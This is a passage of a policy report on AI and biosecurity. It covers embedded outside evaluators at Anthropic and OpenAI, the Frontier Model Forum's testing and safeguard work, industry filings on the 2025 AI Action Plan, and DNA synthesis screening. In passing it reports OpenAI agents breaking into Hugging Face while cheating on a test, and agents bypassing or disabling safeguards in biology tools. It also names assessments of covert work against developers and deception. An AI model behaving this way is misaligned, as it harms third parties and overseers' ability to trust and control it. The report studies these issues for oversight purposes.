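There is a good argument that this testing contributes to national biodefense. It combines the companies' models with government experts' knowledge of how states and terrorists have tried to make biological weapons. By testing models early, officials can learn what attackers may soon be able to do and adjust their plans for vaccines, disease surveillance or DNA screening. This helps only if the results reach the agencies that do that work and those agencies act on them. The TRAINS Taskforce could help get the results to those agencies.

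The companies also cite accountability as a reason for admitting outside testers. "We want to be publicly accountable for the decisions we're making," Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some material would help malicious actors and some, such as details of training and computing power, was commercially sensitive. Outside evaluators, it said, could see the evidence and report reasoned conclusions to the public. In a post quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI wrote that public reports from independent assessors could give people "a clearer view" of how companies handle risk.

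The risk of helping malicious actors is a particularly strong reason to withhold information in biology, because a full report on what a model can do might include instructions. It is a weaker reason to withhold scores, comparisons or a general description of the method, all of which the UK institute published in 2024 without releasing its questions. Redactions can also protect commercial secrets, and readers need to know which of the two reasons applied.

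NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported that evaluators are in a weak position because they depend on the companies for access and have no uniform set of rules to appeal to. The companies' own Frontier Model Forum has published papers on evaluation methods, but these are not binding. Alex Mallen, of the nonprofit Redwood Research, told NPR that it is very difficult to learn much from a test about how a model will behave in other settings. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said that tests become less accurate as the systems become more complex. A low score on a biology test is therefore only weak reassurance, because the testers may have prompted the model poorly, or a determined user with more time and better software might get more out of it.

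### Outside evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to go further by admitting outside evaluators to their offices and giving them access like an employee's. That month they also signed a White House accord calling for independent evaluators. The pressure came mostly from incidents in which AI systems had acted outside their instructions. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. None of these incidents involved biology, which has affected what the new evaluators examine.

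Anthropic acted first, announcing on 15 October that six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of its own risk assessors. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported that METR can publish without prior approval, although Anthropic can require redactions in limited areas, including customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model design. METR can comment publicly on the redactions, including on whether it thinks they were justified.

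Anthropic gives evaluators three levels of access, and METR has the highest. Evaluators on the middle level see less but, like METR, can publish without permission. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is on the lowest level, where organizations carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval before they publish, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

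Anthropic had earlier named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* noted that Anthropic pays for Accenture's work and that the two companies already had a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic acknowledged that standards for funding, access and reporting were unsettled, and said it was discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money.

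Even under the best terms, a published assessment can omit much of the evidence, as an early METR report shows. On 5 November METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), about how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is better than leaving the gaps unmarked, because readers know roughly how much they are taking on trust, but they still can't check the reasoning.

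OpenAI announced its own program on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four organizations:

| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, then two public reports |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward), and the company's monitoring | Sets its own priorities within the chosen run and the agreed access |
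| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception and similar behavior | Six-week pilot on site |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers but will publish some findings |

Many safety researchers thought this fell well short of employee-like access. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo's staff can talk freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. They can't publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and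 explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI may also ask for redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argued that a truly independent investigation would not let the company decide so much of what investigators see. Mother Jones' parent organization has sued OpenAI. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) considered the four evaluators credible choices and welcomed the voluntary program, but concluded that it did not meet the pledge OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had made in September.

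OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no established standards yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It told NPR that assessors could ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. That may be enough in practice, but at the end of November the program was only two weeks old, and Apollo's four months would run into 2027.

Biology has only a small place in these programs. OpenAI said its first assessments focused on whether models behave as intended during training and internal use, which is a different question from whether a customer could use one to make a pathogen. SecureBio's biosecurity specialists need Anthropic's permission to publish, while METR does not. Anthropic is reasonably worried about releasing dangerous biological details, but it could address this as it did with METR, by listing in advance what SecureBio must leave out and letting it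 publish the rest.

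## The Frontier Model Forum's biosecurity work

Without shared methods, companies that test their own models for biological risk cannot easily compare their results, and outside evaluators have the same problem. Six large US technology companies work on this together through the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit they fund and oversee. The Forum has published guidance on biological testing and safeguards, set up a channel for members to warn each other about threats, and helped fund research.

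### Members, money and decisions

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum on 26 July 2023, the day after Amodei testified to the Senate. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, according to the dated list in the Forum's *Publications*. *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), which the Forum's executive director gave to a House subcommittee in June 2026, lists the same six members. xAI, which had agreed to government testing a month earlier, was not among them. A later post, *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, quoted officials from every member except Meta. This is weak evidence that Meta had left, and the Forum did not announce a departure.

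A company that wants to join the Frontier Model Forum must show that it can build frontier models or deploy them at scale, and must publicly acknowledge that these models pose risks. The Forum's *Membership* page also requires a safety review process that "may lead to the delay or suspension" of a release, and a commitment to help pay for the Forum's work for at least three years. The criteria do not specify what a model must do to trigger a delay, and they include no penalty for a member that releases a model its reviewers thought unsafe.

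Members' fees fund the Forum, as it explains in *Our mission*. Its revenue was $2 million in the 2024 fiscal year and $3 million in 2025, according to its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025). That pays for workshops and papers, but it is a small budget for addressing what members describe as a risk to public safety.

Each member company has one representative on the operating board that oversees Meserole. Several representatives run policy for their companies, including Anthropic's head of global affairs and OpenAI's head of national security policy. At the launch, the founders also promised an advisory board with "a diversity of backgrounds and perspectives" (*Our purpose*). The Forum's current description of its governance mentions only the director and the members' board.

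The Forum holds regular meetings of specialists from the member companies and from outside, then publishes biology "issue briefs" based on the discussions. The annual report describes no vote or formal sign-off by the companies. The briefs typically present "preliminary thinking" across the members, and where the members differ, the Forum tends to list the options without choosing one. This lets six competitors publish together, but a company can help write a brief without promising to follow it.

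### How the Forum classifies biological tests

In December 2024 the Frontier Model Forum published a taxonomy of biological safety tests, which sorts them by method and by what they measure. It describes three main methods:

- **Benchmarks** are fixed sets of questions or tasks that testers can give to many models and score in the same way. One example is LAB-Bench, from the research organization FutureHouse, which covers skills used in biology research.
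- **Red-team exercises** involve people trying to draw harmful help out of a model, changing their approach as it responds. OpenAI did this with GPT-4 in 2023.
- **Controlled studies** measure uplift by comparing people who have a model with people who don't. OpenAI ran one in 2024 on whether a model could help someone create a biological threat.

Controlled studies are the slowest of the three methods because researchers have to recruit and supervise participants. The Forum's brief ends with a list of 18 published works that describe or mention biological tests. Twelve used benchmarks and six used controlled studies, and some used more than one method. The list was not exhaustive, but it suggests that at the end of 2024 most public evidence was about models' biological knowledge, and less was about what people could do with the models.

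The taxonomy also separates four subjects that a test can cover:

| Subject | What testers want to know | Example of a task |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge | Does the model know general biology? | Answering questions about biological facts and concepts |
| Scientific reasoning | Can it do the thinking that research requires? | Writing a literature review or interpreting a graph |
| Hazardous biological knowledge | Does it know what someone would need for a particular step towards a weapon? | Helping a user work out why a step failed |
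| Automated processes | Can it carry out a step by itself? | Running part of a research process without a person directing it |

A high score on the first subject is much less worrying than a high score on the third, and a company that reports only "biology performance" could be describing either. For hazardous knowledge, the Forum divides making a weapon into stages, from the initial idea to releasing the agent and trying to amplify the harm. The stage of acquiring materials includes whether a model could help someone disguise an order for synthetic DNA. AI could therefore weaken DNA screening while making it more important, and a developer can test for this ability before releasing a model.

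The Forum did not recommend a minimum set of tests or a passing score.

### Reporting and thresholds

Most frontier developers publish reports on their new models that cover chemical and biological testing, according to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025). The Forum's brief *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* proposes three tiers for reporting such tests: information for the public, information for trusted experts only, and information the company keeps to itself. The Forum worried that a report could give away instructions or simply draw attention to the possibility of misuse. Those are good reasons to restrict some details, but under this system the company being judged decides which details go in which tier.

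A brief from May 2025 addresses when a model becomes dangerous enough to need more protection. According to the summary in the Forum's annual report, members were converging on a "core biosafety threshold", the point at which a model's biological abilities "may require further assessments and/or enhanced safeguards". A common threshold would make it harder for a company to win customers by calling a model safe when its competitors would have restricted it. But because the wording is "may require", a company whose model crosses the threshold can still decide that nothing further is necessary.

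### Safeguards inside and outside the AI companies

The Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (July 2025) surveys ways to prevent biological misuse. It compares the safety frameworks that Forum members had published and identifies only two safeguards that appear in all of them: training models to refuse dangerous requests, and automatically monitoring what users ask and what the model answers. Some frameworks also mention removing dangerous material from training data or releasing a model to small groups first.

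The Forum listed identity verification for access to certain capabilities as an experimental or proposed measure. It was concerned about privacy, stolen identities and inconvenience to legitimate users. DNA providers face similar problems, yet federal guidance has asked them to check their customers since 2010. The comparison is inexact because AI companies have far more users, most of whom never ask about pathogens. It is closer for a company that offers advanced biological help to selected researchers, which is the kind of restricted access the Forum's proposal was aimed at.

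The brief also covers "societal safeguards", which other people operate outside the AI system. The Frontier Model Forum gave three reasons for needing them. First, several imperfect barriers are safer than one, provided they don't all fail for the same reason. Second, existing protections inside models have known weaknesses, especially in openly released models, where users may be able to train the refusals away. Third, capable models become cheaper to build over time, and one company's safeguards do little good once a competitor has released an equally capable model without any.

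The third reason is the strongest argument for DNA screening in the Forum's work, since screening does not depend on which model the customer uses. The Forum described screening as a "critical chokepoint" between a digital design and physical material. It suggested that AI developers could help by telling providers about new kinds of misuse and by working with them on better screening software. It also noted that some providers did not screen because the law did not require it, but it did not call for a legal requirement in the brief.

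In *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), the Forum turned to AI agents, which can plan a task and use other software to complete it. Specialized biology programs are often hard to use because a person has to choose the right one, prepare the data, write code to connect it to other programs and interpret the results. An agent could do much of this for a novice, and could also help an expert design something more dangerous than they could alone.

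Builders of biology software can add protections, but the Forum cited experimental work by RAND suggesting that AI agents may ignore, bypass or disable them. The Forum concluded that AI developers should consider restricting access, keeping logs and having people review high-risk work. It again stressed DNA screening, saying that improved software could catch some dangerous sequences that AI had rewritten or a buyer had split into fragments, but that screening methods would have to keep adapting.

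### Sharing warnings and paying for research

In March 2025 the members signed an agreement to share information about risks specific to frontier AI. *FMF Information Sharing* lists the three kinds of information it covers:

- weaknesses in a model, such as a new jailbreak
- threats from people trying to steal or tamper with models
- "capabilities of concern", including abilities that could help someone develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons

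If one company found a jailbreak that made its model give advice on pathogens, for example, it could warn the others, who could check whether the jailbreak worked on their models too. This is probably the Forum's most practical contribution to preventing misuse, because people can easily try another model when one refuses. But the agreement is voluntary and the channel is private, so outsiders cannot judge how quickly members report problems or whether they fix them.

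Meserole told Congress that companies also need clearer guidance on what they can share under antitrust and export control law. Antitrust law restricts cooperation between competitors, and a company's lawyers may advise against sharing information when the rules are unclear. He also wanted the government to explain when it might have to disclose sensitive information that companies provide voluntarily.

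The Forum makes its grants through the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million initiative that the Forum's four founding companies and several philanthropic donors set up in late 2023. The fund's first round gave $4 million to 12 recipients, including for biological tests. The second, in November 2025, gave more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients for work on biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content. The annual report does not give a separate total for biology, which received only part of the $12 million.

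Two biology grants produced tests for others to use. SecureBio developed the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about practical problems in virus research, many with photographs or microscope images. The questions are closer to the practical help a novice would need than a knowledge quiz is. SecureBio made the test available to AI companies, regulators and academic researchers. Nemesys Insights wrote about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats, but had not released them by the end of 2025 because reviewers were still checking whether the prompts themselves were dangerous.

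### What the Forum asked of government in December 2024

In late 2024, the US AI Safety Institute asked for advice on AI models built specifically for chemistry and biology, such as programs that design proteins. The Forum replied on 3 December with *FMF Comment on US AISI RFI* (2024), which focused on how those models might interact with general-purpose ones.

Most of its recommendations were for research. It called for experts to work out realistic ways someone might combine the two kinds of model, then design tests for each. It encouraged NIST to invest in methods that could distinguish the risks of general chatbots from those of specialized programs, and to ask the Department of Energy what it had learned from testing scientific models. It also proposed studying whether AI could help someone hide their work on a weapon, get around laboratory security, or gain access to restricted biological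 models. It suggested that government AI safety institutes could help set norms for how much companies should publish about biological tests.

The Forum proposed no new obligations for AI developers, such as having to run the tests it described, report the results to the government or hold back a model that performed too well on them. Instead, it pointed to voluntary work already under way, including its meetings with experts and its connection with the AI Safety Fund. The institute had asked mainly about science and methods, so the omission does not prove that the members opposed binding rules. But the comment's proposals would have given the government more research to fund without changing the companies' legal obligations. The Forum also answered questions on strengthening existing biodefense measures without mentioning DNA screening.

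### No joint call for mandatory screening

The Forum appears never to have called for a law requiring DNA synthesis screening. By September 2026 it had listed five formal comments to the US government, none of them about screening. Its March 2025 *Request for Information on the Development of an AI Action Plan* supported voluntary government testing of AI models but did not mention DNA orders. The closest it has come is a footnote in the July 2026 brief on agents, which cites the June 2026 letter supporting mandatory screening beside a sentence about the importance of screening in general. The heads of two members, OpenAI and Anthropic, had signed that letter, as had the head of Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory of a third member, Google, but they did not need the Forum's agreement to sign.

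The Forum has a policy against lobbying, and Meserole told the subcommittee that he would not advocate "specific policy measures". He wanted the Forum to be a trusted source of information about AI, and taking sides on bills could damage that trust. The Forum has still asked the government for research money, support for voluntary testing and clearer legal guidance on sharing information, all of which would help its members without imposing new rules on them. Supporting a particular bill would be more obviously lobbying, so it is reasonable for the Forum to treat that differently. Because the Forum does not take sides on bills, its statements about the value of screening are not evidence that all six companies want a mandate.

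### Shared methods without enforcement

The Forum describes its job as identifying good practice, advancing research and helping people share information. Judged by those aims, it has done useful work. The virology test gives companies and regulators a common measure, and the taxonomy makes it easier to see when two companies have tested different things. The Forum could still do more of this in biology. Its late-2026 system for rating jailbreaks scores how much dangerous ability a jailbreak unlocks and how easily someone could find and use it, but covers only cyberattacks.

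Each company's own safety framework determines whether the methods change what it does. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* concluded that these frameworks "have weak teeth" because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who makes the final decision. The institute was assessing the companies rather than the Forum, but the Forum says it played a key role in developing such frameworks. The Forum has no published power to make a member follow one, and a joint promise to delay dangerous products might raise antitrust questions. A legislature could require companies to run the kinds of tests the Forum has defined and give a regulator the power to act on the results.

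## 2025: what the companies asked of the US AI Action Plan

On 23 January 2025, President Trump ordered his staff to write an AI Action Plan to keep the United States dominant in AI. The White House science office (OSTP) requested public comments in February, and the large AI companies replied in March. This was a good time to ask for DNA synthesis screening, because OSTP had written the 2024 screening Framework, Trump had just revoked the executive order behind it, and many laboratories and DNA providers were unsure whether the Framework still applied. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the Frontier Model Forum sent OSTP proposals, but none mentioned screening.

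### The four industry filings

Anthropic (2025) wrote first, on 6 March. On 13 March, Lehane (2025), who ran global affairs at OpenAI, sent OpenAI's proposals, and Google filed its *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology Policy's Request for Information* (2025). The Forum submitted its *FMF Response* (2025) on 14 March.

The Forum's filing contains only what six competing companies agreed to submit, so it is weak evidence of what the other three members, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, each wanted.

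| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Biological risk** | Reported that its newest model had become better at helping with parts of weapons development | Listed CBRN once, as an example of a national security risk | Named CBRN as a subject for research and testing | Described CBRN and advanced cyber threats as its main focus |
| **Government testing of models** | Wanted much more of it, and would support a legal requirement if there was evidence of critical risks | Wanted it to be voluntary, with benefits for companies that took part | Wanted voluntary tests that other countries would accept | Wanted voluntary tests before and after release |
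| **Synthesis screening** | No request | No request | No request | No request |
| **Biodefense money** | No request | No request, though it wanted funding for custom national security models | No request, though it wanted incentives for CBRN research with national laboratories | No request, though it wanted investment in the science of testing |
| **Preemption of state AI laws** | No request | Yes, for companies in a voluntary federal program | Yes, for laws that affect frontier models | No request |

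The most likely reason nobody mentioned screening is that in early 2025 these companies still saw biological misuse as something to find and fix in AI models, to the extent that they discussed it at all. Lack of space doesn't explain the omission, since Anthropic suggested new questions for a Census Bureau survey of how Americans spend their time, and Lehane proposed letting families use education savings accounts to train heating and air-conditioning technicians. Cost doesn't explain it either, because DNA providers would have done the screening.

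### OpenAI's offer: testing in exchange for relief from state laws

Lehane complained mainly about state legislation. He counted 781 AI-related bills that state legislators had already introduced that year, and argued that a patchwork of state laws would burden American companies and be harder to enforce against Chinese ones. He proposed a voluntary federal program under the Commerce Department, perhaps built on the US AI Safety Institute. Companies that joined would keep officials informed about their models' risks and capabilities, and the government would set up secure federal facilities for testing the models.

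In return, Lehane wanted the government to give participating companies:

- classified intelligence about threats, and tools for reducing risks such as CBRN misuse
- an easier route to government contracts
- strong protection for any information they shared
- protection from liability, including preemption of state rules on the security of frontier models

His example of such a rule was SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of very large AI models. He acknowledged in a footnote that only Congress could preempt state laws, so the White House could at most support the idea.

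Part of this makes sense for biology, because federal officials know about weapons programs and can probably design better tests than a state legislature can, and companies have a reason to join if membership spares them other rules. But the exchange was very uneven, since the relief from state law would have been binding while the testing would have been "purely voluntary and optional". Lehane did not specify how many models a company would have to submit, when it would have to submit them, or what it would have to do if testers found that one could help someone make a pathogen.

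The liability protection was also vague. Lehane wrote of "liability protections including preemption", which suggests he wanted more than preemption, but he did not say whether people harmed by a model could still sue. A better version would have removed the protection from any company that withheld a model or ignored a serious finding. Without such a condition, a company could have escaped state rules and still released a model that had done alarmingly well on a biology test.

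Google asked for preemption without tying it to participation in a testing program. It wanted a single national framework for frontier models, focused on national security, and complained that policymakers had for too long paid "disproportionate attention to the risks" of AI. It also proposed that a developer's home government test its models and that other countries accept the results. This would avoid much duplicated work, but foreign governments would be relying on American tests that were voluntary and whose results they might never see in full.

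On liability, Google argued that whoever has the most control over a step in an AI system's lifecycle should be responsible for that step. It also argued that developers should not be responsible for misuse by customers or end users. These positions are hard to reconcile for biological misuse. The developer chooses what biological data a model is trained on and how firmly the model refuses dangerous requests. If the developer also runs the chatbot, as Google does with Gemini, it is best placed to notice a user asking how to make a pathogen. By Google's principle, the developer should be responsible for at least those steps, just as a DNA provider should be responsible for checking its orders.

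### Anthropic's conditional support for required testing

Anthropic gave by far the most detail about biological risk. It wrote that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its newest model, showed "concerning improvements" in its ability to support aspects of biological weapons development. Anthropic based this on its own tests and said that voluntary exercises with the US and UK institutes had validated the finding. It also expected AI systems to be able to match Nobel Prize winners in most fields, including biology, as early as late 2026.

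Anthropic had also tested R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that anyone can download. R1 answered most of Anthropic's questions about making biological weapons, even when the questioner's intent was clearly malicious. Anthropic did not think R1 was capable enough to be a national security danger itself, but it worried about more capable future models that would answer such questions just as readily.

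Anthropic concluded that the government needed to be able to test any powerful model quickly, whether American or foreign. It asked the administration to keep the AI Safety Institute and to have NIST develop national security tests with the defense and intelligence agencies. It also wanted the testers to have access to classified computers.

Anthropic took a middle position on compulsory testing. It wrote that the government should require developers to test for critical national security risks "if there is evidence" that AI systems pose them, but that the government first needed the ability to produce and weigh that evidence. That order is reasonable, because a legal duty to test for biological risk achieves little if nobody has a good test.

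But the condition was very loose, because Anthropic did not say how much evidence would be enough or who would judge it. Anthropic had just presented evidence that it called concerning, so readers could disagree about whether a requirement was nearly due or years away. The position was also weaker than the one Amodei took in the Senate in 2023, when he wanted models to have to pass safety tests before release. In the 2025 filing, Anthropic supported requiring tests but did not mention requiring models to pass them. The change of government may explain some of this caution, since Trump had recently revoked even Biden's requirement to report test results.

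Anthropic's findings about R1 would also have supported a request for DNA screening, which works even against someone who has used an open model.

### The nonprofits that did ask for screening

Two biosecurity organizations argued for screening in the same round of comments to OSTP. *Response to AI Action Plan Request for Comment* (Hopkins, Cicero and Inglesby, 2025), written on behalf of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, asked the administration to preserve and reaffirm the 2024 Framework, because someone who had obtained dangerous help from an AI model would still need physical materials to carry out an attack.

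The center runs a website that helps laboratories and DNA providers comply with the Framework, and it was getting many questions about whether the rules remained in force. It thought this uncertainty had probably made providers slower to sign up. Hopkins and colleagues suggested extending the April 2025 deadline by a couple of months and asking the people affected what guidance they needed. They also worried that, without clear direction from the White House, funding agencies might never adopt the stricter rules planned for 2026 on short sequences and benchtop synthesizers.

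They were less alarmed than Anthropic about existing AI. They thought current models could not yet cause biological harm on a very large scale, although progress over the next year or two might change that. Their support for screening therefore didn't depend on Anthropic's account of what Claude could do.

They also suggested, less convincingly, that safety standards can help an industry grow, noting that the US companies that screen DNA orders are market leaders. But large, established companies can afford screening more easily than small ones, so the leaders' success may be why they screen rather than a result of screening.

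Carter and Teran's *Public Comment* for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) made screening the first of its four requests. It asked the government to update the Framework every two years because AI and biotechnology were changing so fast. It also asked the government to promote screening abroad, to reduce the risk from foreign providers and stop them from gaining an advantage over American ones by skipping the checks.

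Both organizations also wanted the government to keep testing AI models. The Johns Hopkins group thought the tests should focus on abilities that could lead to a pandemic. Scientists and security experts convened by the center had identified seven, including designing new kinds of virus that evade immunity. If the government told companies which abilities mattered most, they could avoid running dozens of expensive tests for lesser dangers.

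The Johns Hopkins filing also came closest of these six to asking for biodefense money. It recommended investing in data and computing power so that AI could help with tasks such as predicting how viruses will mutate, detecting outbreaks and developing vaccines.

### Trump's order on biological research

Trump answered part of the question about the Framework on 5 May 2025, when he signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*. The order deals mainly with gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a pathogen more harmful or transmissible, and does not mention AI. Trump accused the Biden administration of allowing dangerous experiments with too little oversight, and cited COVID-19 as a warning.

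It gave OSTP 90 days to revise or replace the Framework so that providers would adopt "comprehensive, scalable, and verifiable" screening. Agencies that fund life-sciences research would still have to ensure that the buyers they funded used only compliant providers. OSTP missed the deadline. The White House did not release a national screening policy until 5 November 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues*.

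Trump's order made two important changes to the 2024 approach. The first was to add penalties. Every federal life-sciences grant or contract would make compliance "material" to the government's decision to pay, which makes it easier to sue a recipient for fraud if it falsely claims to comply. A laboratory that broke the rules could lose its current funding immediately and be ineligible for new life-sciences grants for up to five years. The government could also treat one researcher's violation as a violation by the whole university. These penalties applied to DNA buyers with federal grants or contracts, and the order set none for providers with poor screening.

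Second, Trump gave OSTP 180 days to develop a strategy that included extending screening to buyers without federal money, whom the Framework did not cover. If the government lacked the legal power to do this, OSTP was to help draft a legislative proposal.

In *Executive Order on Safety and Security in Biological Research Holds Promise*, NTI welcomed the order's screening provisions but warned that other parts threatened research the country needed to prepare for pandemics. NTI had asked for updates every two years, but the order required a review only every four.

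Biosecurity specialists then tried to influence the new version. In June, *Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening elements of EO 14292* (Mackelprang, 2025) set out recommendations from the Engineering Biology Research Consortium. The main one was to require federally funded researchers to buy from providers whose sequence screening had passed an outside assessment by January 2026. On 9 July, Weathers sent OSTP the proposals he had written for Americans for Responsible Innovation.

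### The Action Plan's biosecurity section

The White House published the Action Plan two weeks later, on 23 July, the date on which the think tank CNAS released its experts' comments in *Noteworthy* (2025). In the White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, "Invest in Biosecurity" is the last heading in the final part, which covers international diplomacy and security. Hopkins, in *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, described three measures under that heading:

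- **Screening as a condition of funding.** Institutions that receive federal money for scientific research would have to use DNA providers and synthesis machines with robust sequence screening and customer checks. The government would enforce this instead of relying on providers to vouch for themselves.
- **Shared data about customers.** OSTP would bring government and industry together to develop a way for providers to exchange information that could reveal fraudulent or malicious buyers.
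- **Testing of AI models.** CAISI, the renamed AI Safety Institute, would work with national security agencies and research institutions to build tests of security risks and keep them up to date.

The first measure was close to what Trump had already ordered in May. Its wording covered scientific research in general, while the order's funding rule covered only the life sciences. The May order had also covered buyers without federal money, who did not appear in any of the three measures.

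Sharing data could help providers detect when a customer splits an order among them. Hopkins suggested that NIST choose an independent body to hold the data, so that providers could report suspicious orders without seeing each other's customers. She expected this to need money from Congress. Despite the heading, none of the three measures committed the government to spending on vaccines, treatments or disease surveillance.

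Anthropic published its response on the day the plan came out. It wrote that many of the plan's recommendations "reflect" its March submission, including those for faster data center permits and easier government purchasing of AI. It was pleased that CAISI would keep testing models for national security risks. It cited biological weapons as a reason to invest more in that work but did not mention DNA screening.

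Anthropic's main complaints about federal policy were that the administration had decided to let Nvidia sell its H20 AI chips to China and that the plan did too little about transparency. It wanted leading developers to be required to report publicly on their safety tests and on how they manage catastrophic risks, ideally under a single national standard. But it continued to oppose blocking state laws if the federal government failed to act. OpenAI and Google had both asked for preemption of state laws in March, and their disagreement with Anthropic continued in later fights over AI legislation.

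### How much credit the companies deserve

The companies' lobbying probably did not produce the screening requirement. None of the four industry filings asked for one, while both nonprofits did. More importantly, Trump had already ordered the requirement in May, for reasons related to risky research and COVID-19. Hopkins traced the funding condition back further, to Biden's 2023 order on AI. The White House's AI plan in July largely repeated existing policy.

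The data-sharing measure was newer, and biosecurity specialists again have a stronger claim than the companies to having influenced it. Hopkins described it as one of her center's main recommendations for the new Framework. Weathers had proposed a similar system, but only two weeks before the plan came out, probably too late to make much difference. Neither case proves influence, because officials may have reached the same idea independently and advocates have an interest in claiming success, as Anthropic did for the parts of the plan that it liked.

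The companies have a stronger claim to credit for the testing measure, since all four filings supported government testing. Lehane had also suggested making the AI Safety Institute a single "front door" to the federal government for AI companies, which is very similar to CAISI's role since June as the industry's main contact for testing. The companies share the credit with the Johns Hopkins center and NTI, which had both asked the government to keep the institute.

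The companies may also have had an indirect influence. They had been warning since 2023 that AI could help people make biological weapons, and without those warnings the White House might not have put a section on biosecurity in an AI plan. Companies also talk to officials in private, and public filings would not show requests made there. But Anthropic's long list of areas where it agreed with the plan did not include screening, which would be an odd omission if the company had lobbied for screening.

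## How the companies' biological risk findings changed their requests

In June 2025, three months after the filings on the AI Action Plan, OpenAI suggested strengthening DNA synthesis screening. A year later, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind asked Congress to require screening. Around June 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic had also begun treating their newest models as if they could help a novice make a biological weapon. Neither company had proved that its models could do this, and experiments since then have had mixed results.

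### What the ratings claim

Anthropic and OpenAI choose safeguards by comparing each new model with thresholds they set in advance. Google DeepMind has a similar system of "critical capability levels". In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each had one biological threshold for helping people with little training and a higher one for more advanced help, including the design of new weapons.

| Level | What a model at this level could do | What the company concluded in 2025 |
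|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) | Significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make or obtain a CBRN weapon and use it | Could not rule this out for Claude Opus 4 |
| Anthropic, ASL-4 | Substantially help a moderately resourced state program, for example by designing a new weapon | Ruled this out for Claude Opus 4 |
| OpenAI, "High" | Give meaningful help to novices with basic relevant training, enabling them to create a biological or chemical threat | Had no definitive evidence for ChatGPT agent, but applied the safeguards |
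| OpenAI, "Critical" | Help design a new threat that is feasible and dangerous (the ability OpenAI's experts tested for) | Experts rated none of their test conversations "Critical" |

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with ASL-3 safeguards. These included programs that check questions and answers for a narrow class of weapons information, and more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model. Anthropic wrote that it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 needed this much protection. Most of its tests were "rule-out" tests, which are meant to show that a model is safely below a threshold, and Opus 4 did too well for Anthropic to be confident that it was. This was a good reason for caution, but a model that fails a rule-out test may still be below the threshold.

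OpenAI took a similar position on 17 July with ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and run software by itself. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) said OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It argued that the company's earlier models had already been close to the threshold, and that several small improvements could carry a model over it even if none looked important alone. That is a sensible argument for acting early, but it makes the date of the rating a poor guide to when the risk rose.

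Fortune (2025) quoted an OpenAI staff member who thought releasing the agent without such safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible." The biosecurity group NTI praised OpenAI in *Risky Business* for acting before it had proof. OpenAI then gave the reasoning version of GPT-5 the same rating, with the same caveat.

Neither company thought its model had reached the higher level. OpenAI hired specialists from Signature Science, which works on biology and national security, to test whether ChatGPT agent could help create new threats. They found that it could summarize published work on the subject but was not significantly more helpful than existing resources for designing something feasible and dangerous.

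The 2025 warnings were about novices, who would probably try to copy a known pathogen. DNA screening is better suited to that threat than to newly designed pathogens, which would be harder for a provider to recognize.

### Models against virologists

The best-known comparison of AI models with expert virologists comes from SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory problems. Each question lists several statements, and the person or model has to pick all the true ones and no others. The virologists had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except AI models and colleagues.

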